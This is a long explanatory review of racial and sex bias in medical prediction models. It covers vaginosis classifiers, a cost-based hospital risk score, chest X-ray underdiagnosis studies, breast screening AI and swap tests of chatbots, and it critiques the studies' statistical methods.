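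Nugent and colleagues mainly checked whether different laboratories gave the same smear a similar score, and they used the cut-off of 7 to compare their method with an older one. Good agreement between laboratories does not show that this cut-off separates healthy women from ill ones in any group.

The cut-off may also have caused some of the models' errors. Scores from 4 to 6 count as intermediate, but the 2023 study treated them as negative. A woman who scores 6 can have almost the same bacteria as one who scores 7, so a group with many intermediate scores would get more false positives from any model. This might be why Hispanic women had the most false positives, though the study did not analyse intermediate scores separately.

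### Separate models for each group

Celeste and colleagues also trained support vector machines on one ethnic group at a time. Balanced accuracy fell in all four groups, although separate models should help if a shared model fails because the signs differ between groups. Average precision fell for Asian and Hispanic women but rose for Black and white women.

The most likely reason is that the separate models lost more from having so few examples than they gained from fitting their own group. With a fifth of the women held back for testing, the shared model was trained on about 78 positive cases, while a model for Asian women alone had about 10 and one for white women had eight.

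In another experiment, Celeste and colleagues kept only those of the 251 inputs that differed most between women who tested positive and women who tested negative. When they chose the inputs using only Black women's records, balanced accuracy for Asian women reached 88.9%, higher than when they used Asian women's own records. But Asian women still had the highest false negative rate with every set of inputs.

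Although some studies found that separate training reduces accuracy, Elnaggar, Lammons and Ardizzone (2025), in *Predicting Bacterial Vaginosis Development using Artificial Neural Networks*, report that models predicted future cases more accurately when trained separately on samples from Black and white participants. They analysed 420 samples and report accuracies above 96%. Such figures can depend heavily on which women are in the test set. *Predicting bacterial vaginosis incidence using artificial neural networks*, which covers the same task with 1,201 samples from only 58 women, reports 93% accuracy on one held-out set of women but an average of 71.5% across repeated tests with different women held out.

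In a 2026 follow-up, Celeste and colleagues again used separate models for each group, adding 220 women from a Seattle clinic for a total of 616. They tried 30 combinations of classifier and input selection for each group. The best balanced accuracy was 93.2% for Asian women, 93.0% for Black women and 92.3% for white women. The earlier gap for Asian women had disappeared. The lowest result, 86.4%, was for a group called "Other", which now included the Hispanic women.

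These figures are probably too high. The researchers picked the best of 30 combinations by its test results, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. They also selected inputs before setting aside the test data, so information about the test women leaked into training. The best model for Asian women used all the inputs, so only the first problem applies to it. The study also did not test the shared model on each group separately, so it does not show that the gap closed because the models were separate.

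In the follow-up, the researchers tested how much each model relied on a bacterium by shuffling its values among the women and measuring how far balanced accuracy fell. The models for Black and white women depended most on *Gardnerella*, a bacterium linked to the condition. The model for Asian women depended most on three species of *Lactobacillus*. This may reflect a biological difference, but the model for Asian women was a logistic regression and the other two were random forests, and the two methods can use the same data differently.

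Celeste and colleagues mapped how each pair of bacteria affected a diagnosis, with the share of one bacterium on each axis. They plotted the women on each map and gave every point the diagnosis that the full model had given to the nearest woman. The borders between positive and negative areas differed by ethnic group, and the researchers conclude that diagnostic thresholds differ across populations.

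The researchers tested the maps on 1,422 samples from other studies, using each group's maps only on women of that group. Many maps did little better than guessing. The best pair of bacteria reached a balanced accuracy of 77% for white women, 70% for Black women and 66% for the "Other" group. For Asian women the best pair scored 100%, but the data included only 21 Asian women, and the researchers picked that pair using the results of the same test. They say the maps are not accurate enough for clinical diagnosis.

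## A health-risk score that used medical cost to stand for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted medical cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

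This was a commercial product that influenced patients' care, unlike the liver, heart and vaginosis models. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name it, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Optum's Impact Pro. Optum is part of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

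### From insurance claims to a referral

Many hospitals run "care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients get help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which should prevent some emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. The hospital in the study chose patients in three steps:

1. The software took in a year of each patient's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer had left out race.
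2. From these inputs, the software predicted the patient's total medical cost in the following year. That prediction was the risk score.
3. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, the top 3% of scores, for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

A swap test would not have revealed a problem with this score, because race was not an input and changing a patient's recorded race could not change the result.

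### Sicker patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely get all three for a commercial product. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and worse-controlled diabetes than white patients. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research associates with a 30% difference in death rates.

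The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure because it counts only diagnosed illnesses, and doctors cannot diagnose people they never see. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was wider than the recorded one.

The problem was not visible in overall selection rates or average spending. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a larger share of Black patients than white patients exceeded it (about 4.5% compared with 2.8%). Average spending was also higher for Black patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But Black patients were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues also matched patients by specific illnesses, the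 gap was $1,144.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as distance, transport, and jobs or child care that make appointments hard to keep. They also point to distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors, and cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Their data do not show how much each factor contributed. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a pattern of delayed care.

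### How a score can be accurate and unfair

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score *R* meant the same thing for both groups. For an outcome *Y*, such as cost or illness, this requires

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

where *E* is the average among patients with that score. For cost, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. For chronic illness, the two sides differed, as the averages at the automatic cut-off show.

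If less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illness, then Black patients must be sicker than white patients with the same costs. The same score therefore could not mean both the same cost and the same level of illness for the two groups. Predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap.

Consider two invented patients, A and B, who have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, all equally severe. A sees specialists regularly and cost $12,000 last year. B lives far from the clinic, struggles to get time off work and cost $7,000. Suppose a model predicts next year's cost as half of last year's cost plus $1,500 for each illness:

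- **Patient A:** 0.5 × $12,000 + 3 × $1,500 = $10,500
- **Patient B:** 0.5 × $7,000 + 3 × $1,500 = $8,000

If the programme takes everyone above $10,000, it admits A but not B. If B's access to care stays the same, B may well cost $8,000 next year, and the model's predictions for both patients will have been correct. With the same past spending, B would need five illnesses to qualify, while A needs only three. A model that predicted the number of illnesses could rank them equally.

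The health-risk score used medical cost as its label, which was the wrong measure for a score meant to reflect illness. This differs from the hypothetical clinic, where unequal base rates caused the gap. It is closer to the doubt about the Nugent score in the vaginosis models, but more serious.

### What a different label would change

To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

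A corrected score would probably have a smaller effect than the simulated one. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, data that no model could have in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction, so sick white patients below the cut-off never gained a place.

A second experiment is a better guide. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models again excluded race and differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

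| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients accounted for a smaller share of total cost but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter most for savings, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on primary care. The model trained on avoidable cost captured the largest share of it and also selected more Black patients than the total-cost model, so even a hospital interested only in saving money had a reason to stop predicting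 total cost.

Doctors' choices made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

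### The manufacturer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million people with commercial insurance, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because little else had changed. But the test used existing records, so it does not show that any additional Black patients received care.

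UnitedHealth Group publicly said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology. The company added that the product uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. Its statement about cost is correct and consistent with the study, but the problem was that hospitals used a cost prediction to decide who needed help. New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

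### Later research on the cost label

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of racial bias in models trained on a nationally representative US survey to predict high medical spending.

Even critics of common fairness tests accept the result. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), by Coots, Linn, Goel and colleagues, reviews seven medical algorithms and argues that equalizing error rates or referral rates can harm every group. Goel and Corbett-Davies had already criticized error rates as a test of discrimination. The review agrees that cost is a poor proxy for need and that using it diverted care from sicker Black patients to healthier white ones.

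Changing the label may not be the only remedy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, asked which inputs a developer should leave out when cost is the only label available. Let *Y* be true need, *Y′* cost, *Z* an input such as past spending, and *X* the other inputs. They proved that dropping *Z* from a cost model generally improves its predictions of need if

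$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

and the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnoses, those with higher past spending tend to cost more next year but are slightly healthier. Past spending then improves the prediction of cost and worsens the prediction of need.

They tested the idea on synthetic records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year. But the larger model included race, which the commercial score did not, so the experiment does not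 show how much of the improvement came from dropping past spending and how much from dropping race.

A developer can also look for a bad label before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing the same three labels on a small sample. It used 1,024 records, balanced by race, which was about 3% of the available data.

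A more basic criticism, which also applies to the corrected label, is that hospitals wrongly assume the sickest patients benefit most from care management. A patient in a coma is very ill but can gain little from a nurse's phone calls, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while others switched to ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk.

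Clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than expected without the switch. The effect was similar across racial groups. But the clinics were not assigned at random, and the authors include staff of Waymark, the company that ran the programme, so the result needs an independent test.

Sheth and colleagues also note that some randomized trials of care management found large reductions in hospital use, while others found none. This makes it harder to say how much harm the biased score did. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was selected, but not what happened to the patients who missed out.

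### Whether such scores still predict cost

In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. At the hearing, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, he said it was unclear whether the company whose product he had studied was selling the corrected version or the original. He added that none of the companies with similar products had publicly said they had stopped using cost predictions for decisions about health.

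In a review published in a 2025 journal volume, Coots and colleagues call predicting future expenses "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but their source is the 2019 study itself. In April 2026, Sheth and colleagues wrote that Medicaid programmes typically select patients with scores that predict either future cost or future hospital use. Neither paper surveyed the companies that sell the scores, so the share of scores that still predict cost is unknown. Hospitals may not know whether the scores they use predict cost, because according to Obermeyer many developers market cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs".

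## Chest X-ray models that call ill patients healthy more often in some groups

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays. The models called ill patients healthy more often when the patients were women, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid. This was the first large study of this kind of error in X-ray models. The research models ran only on stored images, so their mistakes affected nobody's care.

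The study used 707,626 images from three public collections, one each from a Boston hospital, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had turned the radiologists' written reports into labels for about 14 conditions. The models received only the images, not the patients' sex or race, and the researchers used a single threshold for all groups. Only the Boston records included race and insurance, so the results for those two factors come from one hospital.

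The most important label here is "no finding", which applies when none of the disease labels is positive. A positive prediction for this label means the patient is healthy, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model called healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore the false positive rate for "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focus on this error because hospitals may use such models for triage, to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first. An ill patient whom the model calls healthy goes to the back of the queue, while a patient wrongly diagnosed with a disease still sees a doctor, who can correct the mistake.

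Patients in two disadvantaged groups often had higher underdiagnosis rates than patients in only one. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Researchers call such combined groups intersectional. In the NIH images, however, the model underdiagnosed men more often than women, and patients over 80 more often than younger ones. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the figure for patients over 80 comes from very few images.

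### A model trained without disease labels

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for the same problem in CheXzero. It is a foundation model, a newer kind of model that people can use for many tasks without retraining it for each one. CheXzero learned by matching the Boston X-rays with their written reports, without disease labels. To check for pneumonia, a researcher uses it to compare an X-ray with two sentences, one saying that the patient has pneumonia and one saying that the patient doesn't, and takes the closer match.

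Training a model without labels reduces its exposure to labellers' biases by less than it seems, because the reports contain the radiologists' judgements and were also the source of the labels in the 2021 study.

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on the three chest X-ray collections from the 2021 study, plus one from Spain and one from Vietnam. On 666 Stanford images, the model was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists, or more accurate. Its AUC was 0.938 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 0.919 for lung opacity (a cloudy area) and 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow around the heart). But its rate of missed illness differed more between groups than the radiologists' rate did, especially between white men and Black women.

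On the Boston images, CheXzero called ill patients healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rates were higher still in combined groups such as Black women. Among women, this underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. The group sizes match those of the whole Boston collection, so the test seems to include images CheXzero was trained on. Yang and colleagues report similar disparities in the Stanford, NIH and Vietnamese images, which were new to the model.

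Yang and colleagues used the Spanish collection to check many more conditions. They selected 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected reasonably well. The share of cases CheXzero missed differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules.

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. If a finding appears in 51 images of women and 51 of men, and the model has a 30% chance of missing it in each image, the two miss rates will differ by more than 5 points over half the time. With 500 images of each sex, that happens about 8% of the time. The count of 31 therefore partly reflects how rare some findings are. The paper's confidence interval for multiple nodules, 22.5 to 26.0 points, also looks far too narrow. The finding appears in only 102 images, and if they divide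 about evenly by sex, the interval should extend more than 10 points in each direction.

### A p-value of 10⁻¹³¹ from 666 images

The comparison with radiologists has a similar problem. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the paper gives a p-value of 1.28 × 10⁻¹³¹ for the model having a larger gap between women and men than the radiologists had, and 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the gap between white men and Black women.

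P-values this small cannot come from 666 images. Even if every image showed the disease, half the patients were women, and the model missed the disease in all the women and none of the men, Fisher's exact test would still give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹.

The paper's methods may explain the small p-value. Yang and colleagues measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the same images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap. They did this 1,000 times. They compared the model with the radiologists using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be higher than those in another. If the lists were the resampled gaps, the test treated 2,000 recalculations as independent observations. Using 10,000 resamples would then lower the p-value further without adding any patients. The significance tests in the liver study had the same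 flaw.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, supports this explanation. It describes the same combination of bootstrap and test and reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for a comparison across 42 settings, but two lists of 42 values cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴.

One can also work backwards from the reported p-value. For two lists of *n* values, the test statistic is approximately

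$$z = \frac{(s - 0.5)\,n^2}{\sqrt{n^2(2n+1)/12}}$$

where *s* is the share of all possible pairs in which the model's gap is the larger one. A p-value of 1.28 × 10⁻¹³¹ corresponds to *z* = 24.4. With *n* = 1,000, that gives *s* = 0.81, so the model's gap was larger in about 81% of pairs. Interpreted directly, this is closer to a p-value of 0.2. For white men and Black women the share is about 90%, or a p-value near 0.1. These are rough figures, partly because the model and the radiologists judged the same images.

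This comparison probably included very few Black patients. If the 666 images resemble the full Stanford collection, about 36 show Black patients, about 17 of them women, and only some of these patients had the disease. The claim that CheXzero is less fair than radiologists is therefore plausible but not established. The Boston results do not have this weakness, because they come from hundreds of thousands of images.

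### Unequal models or different patients

For those larger datasets, the main question is what causes the gaps. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the 2021 study could not tell. They name three differences between groups that can produce unequal error rates:

- **Different patients.** Most patients in the data are white, and the groups differ in age.
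- **Different base rates.** In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 and 9% of Black women over 40 had the "no finding" label. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%.
- **Different labelling.** If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the same signs get the label "ill" in one patient and "healthy" in another.

With either of the first two, the signs of disease can mean the same thing in every group, and a developer can correct the gap by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. The third is harder to fix because someone has to relabel the images.

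Faulty labels also undermine the test. The 2021 study split each collection at random into training and test images, so both contained the same labelling errors. A model could therefore look fair by repeating those errors, and be marked wrong for correctly spotting disease that the labels missed. When radiologists checked the software that produced the Stanford labels, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for "no finding" was only 0.76 out of 1. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu also criticized the 2021 study in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022).

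Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained similar models and measured the gaps before and after resampling the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and base rates. The table shows the "no finding" results for the Boston images.

| | Black patients | White patients |
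|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy, original test images | 25% | 19% |
| Healthy patients called ill, original test images | 20% | 25% |
| Ill patients called healthy, resampled test images | 21% | 20% |
| Healthy patients called ill, resampled test images | 23% | 26% |

Resampling cut the underdiagnosis gap from 6 points to 1 and eliminated a 3-point gap in the Stanford images. Age probably explains part of the gap. Black patients in the Boston test images were on average five years younger than white patients, and young people's X-rays are more often clear. When Glocker and colleagues plotted the features the model used, younger patients clustered with the "no finding" cases.

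Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's images with the model trained at the other hospital. The Stanford model wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill white patients in Boston, the same rates as the Boston model. They conclude that the gaps probably come from the mix of patients in the test images and not from what each model learned. Alternatively, doctors at both hospitals may have underdiagnosed the same groups, in which case swapping the models would make no difference.

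Resampling did not remove every gap. In the Stanford images, the model still missed 28% of pleural effusions in Black patients and 22% in white patients, and its AUC was slightly lower for Black patients. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, the same group (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found larger differences in a chest X-ray foundation model, also using the Stanford images. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, that model's performance for women was 7% to 8% below average on "no finding", and its performance for Black patients was 11% to 12% below average on pleural effusion (both relative drops, not percentage points).

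### How much is a threshold effect

In the original Boston results, the model called ill Black patients healthy more often than it did ill white patients, but it wrongly flagged healthy Black patients as ill less often. Both groups had an AUC of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of about 78%, so the model was about equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones in each group. But the shared threshold fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

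Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the same inverse relation and interpreted it as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. They argued that if the models were simply worse for some groups, both kinds of error should rise together. The inverse relation rules out random noise as the main cause, but not a threshold effect, which also makes one error rise as the other falls.

Their own figures also suggest that base rates differed between groups. Among patients the model had cleared, women were less likely to be ill than men, and young patients were less likely to be ill than old ones. A "no finding" result was therefore more reliable for women, even though the model missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men.

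More recent work also suggests that the threshold contributes to these differences. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within one hospital. At a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUC did not differ significantly in any model. In most models, groups with fewer false positives also had more missed cases. Between women and men, false positive rates differed significantly in four of five datasets, and the AUC differed significantly in one. Some recent studies are designed to address the objection. For example, *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its test images before comparing groups.

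According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news item in a pathology magazine, the team behind the 2021 study accepted several of the criticisms, including those about base rates and labels, but maintained that the data contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such models. The team had already argued in the original paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when base rates differ, because a missed patient is worse off whatever the cause.

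The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the Boston hospital had used this model with this threshold, it would have wrongly cleared 25 of every 100 ill Black patients and 19 of every 100 ill white patients. Resampling the test images would not change the results for those patients, but it helps developers identify the remedy. If the threshold is the cause, they can adjust it without retraining the model.

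Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe drawbacks of using separate thresholds. The hospital would need to know each patient's race, a category without clear boundaries. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, and combining sex, race and age creates many small groups. Equalizing the rates of missed illness across groups could also widen the gap in false alarms.

### Recognizing race from an X-ray

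Even if a model isn't told which group a patient belongs to, it can treat groups differently if it can infer the group from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can infer race this way. Models trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

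Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how models predict a patient's race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference to the models' performance. One ninth of an image was usually enough for a model to predict race, and some signal remained even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the models' ability to predict race.

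The ability of models to predict race may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could not predict race from heart ultrasound with similar accuracy and did not transfer well between hospitals. Its experiments suggest that these models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Yang and colleagues found the same ability in CheXzero. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers for 480 Boston images, and it recognized women with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists with over ten years' experience identified sex fairly well from the same images but did barely better than chance on race. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the model might cause the underdiagnosis.

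A model might use race or sex as a demographic shortcut, a pattern that helps it match the labels but has no medical basis. For example, X-rays of Black patients in the Boston data are labeled "no finding" more often. A model that recognizes race could raise the "no finding" score of every Black patient, including those who are ill.

But a model can encode a trait, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's internal numbers, without using it to predict disease. Glocker and colleagues took a network trained only on everyday photographs and trained a new final layer to predict race from the Stanford X-rays. It recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, the same as a network trained to detect disease. Even a network with random settings reached 0.67. Recovering race from a model therefore does little to show that the model uses it, since many networks preserve information about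 race from the image whether or not their task requires it.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether disease classifiers use patient traits. They removed the part of each model's internal numbers that predicted a given trait, retrained the disease classifier and measured how far its AUC fell. The table shows averages over six models.

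| Trait | AUC for recognizing the trait | Drop in AUC for disease after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models therefore encoded sex and race strongly but barely depended on them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for race in CheXzero. AUC still differed between racial groups, by an average of 0.069 across nine models, and the differences varied with the base rates of the diseases. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow these differences.

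This is good evidence that the models do not need race to detect disease, but it does not rule out a shortcut. The method removes only simple, linear traces of race, and a more flexible classifier could still recognize race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also measured AUC, not how often the models missed illness at a shared threshold. A small shift in one group's scores can move many of its patients across the threshold while hardly changing the AUC.

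### Removing the shortcut and changing hospitals

The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that some models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, using six training methods and many settings, to detect three diseases or predict "no finding". Models that encoded demographic traits more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

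A correlation does not prove that encoding causes the gaps, but the researchers also changed how the models were trained. Some of their methods gave more weight to groups on which the model did badly. Other methods were adversarial. They trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and trained the model to make that prediction fail. In images from the same hospital, several of these methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss in AUC.

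Models with smaller gaps between groups in how often they missed illness tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, the trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues had proved. These models also had lower average precision for "no finding".

The gains in fairness often disappeared when the researchers moved the models to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a prediction task and a demographic trait. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps were only weakly related. Accuracy carried over much more reliably than fairness.

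An ordinary model trained on Stanford images had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for women and men there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving the rate for women 3.2 points higher. Testing the model only at Stanford would not have revealed this gap. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test such models on data from outside hospitals.

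A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training did best of the six methods. The p-values for these comparisons have the bootstrap problem described above, so the ranking is less certain than they imply.

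### AI in breast screening

Two studies from March 2026 examined AI for breast cancer screening, which is closer to routine care than the X-ray models. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI with a human as the second reader of mammograms from 45,602 women and found no notable differences between the two by ethnicity, age or deprivation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with the first human reader and reached a similar conclusion.

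Small numbers limit both results. In the first study, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. In the second, AI detected 4.8 points fewer cancers than the human reader among women of mixed ethnicity, with a confidence interval from 16 points fewer to no difference. Both studies compared AI with human readers within each group. If human readers miss more cancers in one ethnic group, an AI that matches them will miss more there too.

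## Chatbots given the same patient with a different race or sex

In the chest X-ray studies, researchers could not fully separate the models' errors from differences between the patients. They can avoid this problem with a chatbot by describing the same patient twice and changing only the race or sex. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer written prompts.

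Young and Matthews (2026) used this kind of swap test in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In one case, a 38-year-old has pain in the left side that started suddenly three hours ago, with vomiting and blood in the urine. The model has to act as an emergency doctor, rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller. The researchers sent eight versions of the case, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and kept every other word the same.

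The two patients in each pair have the same age, symptoms and test results, so differences in base rates or in how a disease appears cannot explain a different answer, although they could in the liver and X-ray studies.

A different answer may still be medically reasonable. Sickle cell disease, for instance, is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor might consider it sooner in a Black patient. It is much harder to find a medical reason to give different painkillers to two people with the same broken leg who differ only in race or sex.

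### How often a chatbot changes its own answer

The random variation in a chatbot's answers distorts a common measure of bias, the share of answers that change when the patient's race or sex changes. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains how. Suppose a model recommends a scan with probability *p* for a man and *q* for an otherwise identical woman. The chance that the two answers differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

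The fraction on the right is how often the model gives different answers when the same prompt is repeated, averaged over the two patients. Bias adds only the square of the gap between the two patients' recommendation rates. If the model recommends the scan 50% of the time for the man and 40% for the woman, their answers differ 50% of the time, but repeated prompts already give different answers 49% of the time. The 10-point disadvantage for women therefore adds only one point to the share of changed answers. Comparing how often the model recommends the scan for each group shows the gap much more clearly.

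Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and 20.3% of six models' answers changed. It is hard to tell how many of those changes were due to race or sex. Young and Matthews cite rates of 2.5% to 23.7% for answers changing on other clinical tasks when models received the same prompt again. The added sentence also gave patients a default age of 45, even in a case about a newborn, so some answers may have changed for that reason.

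### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine language models in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave the models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a 2025 press release from Mount Sinai, which led the study, the patient's background sometimes changed the models' recommendations on how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to arrange a mental health evaluation.

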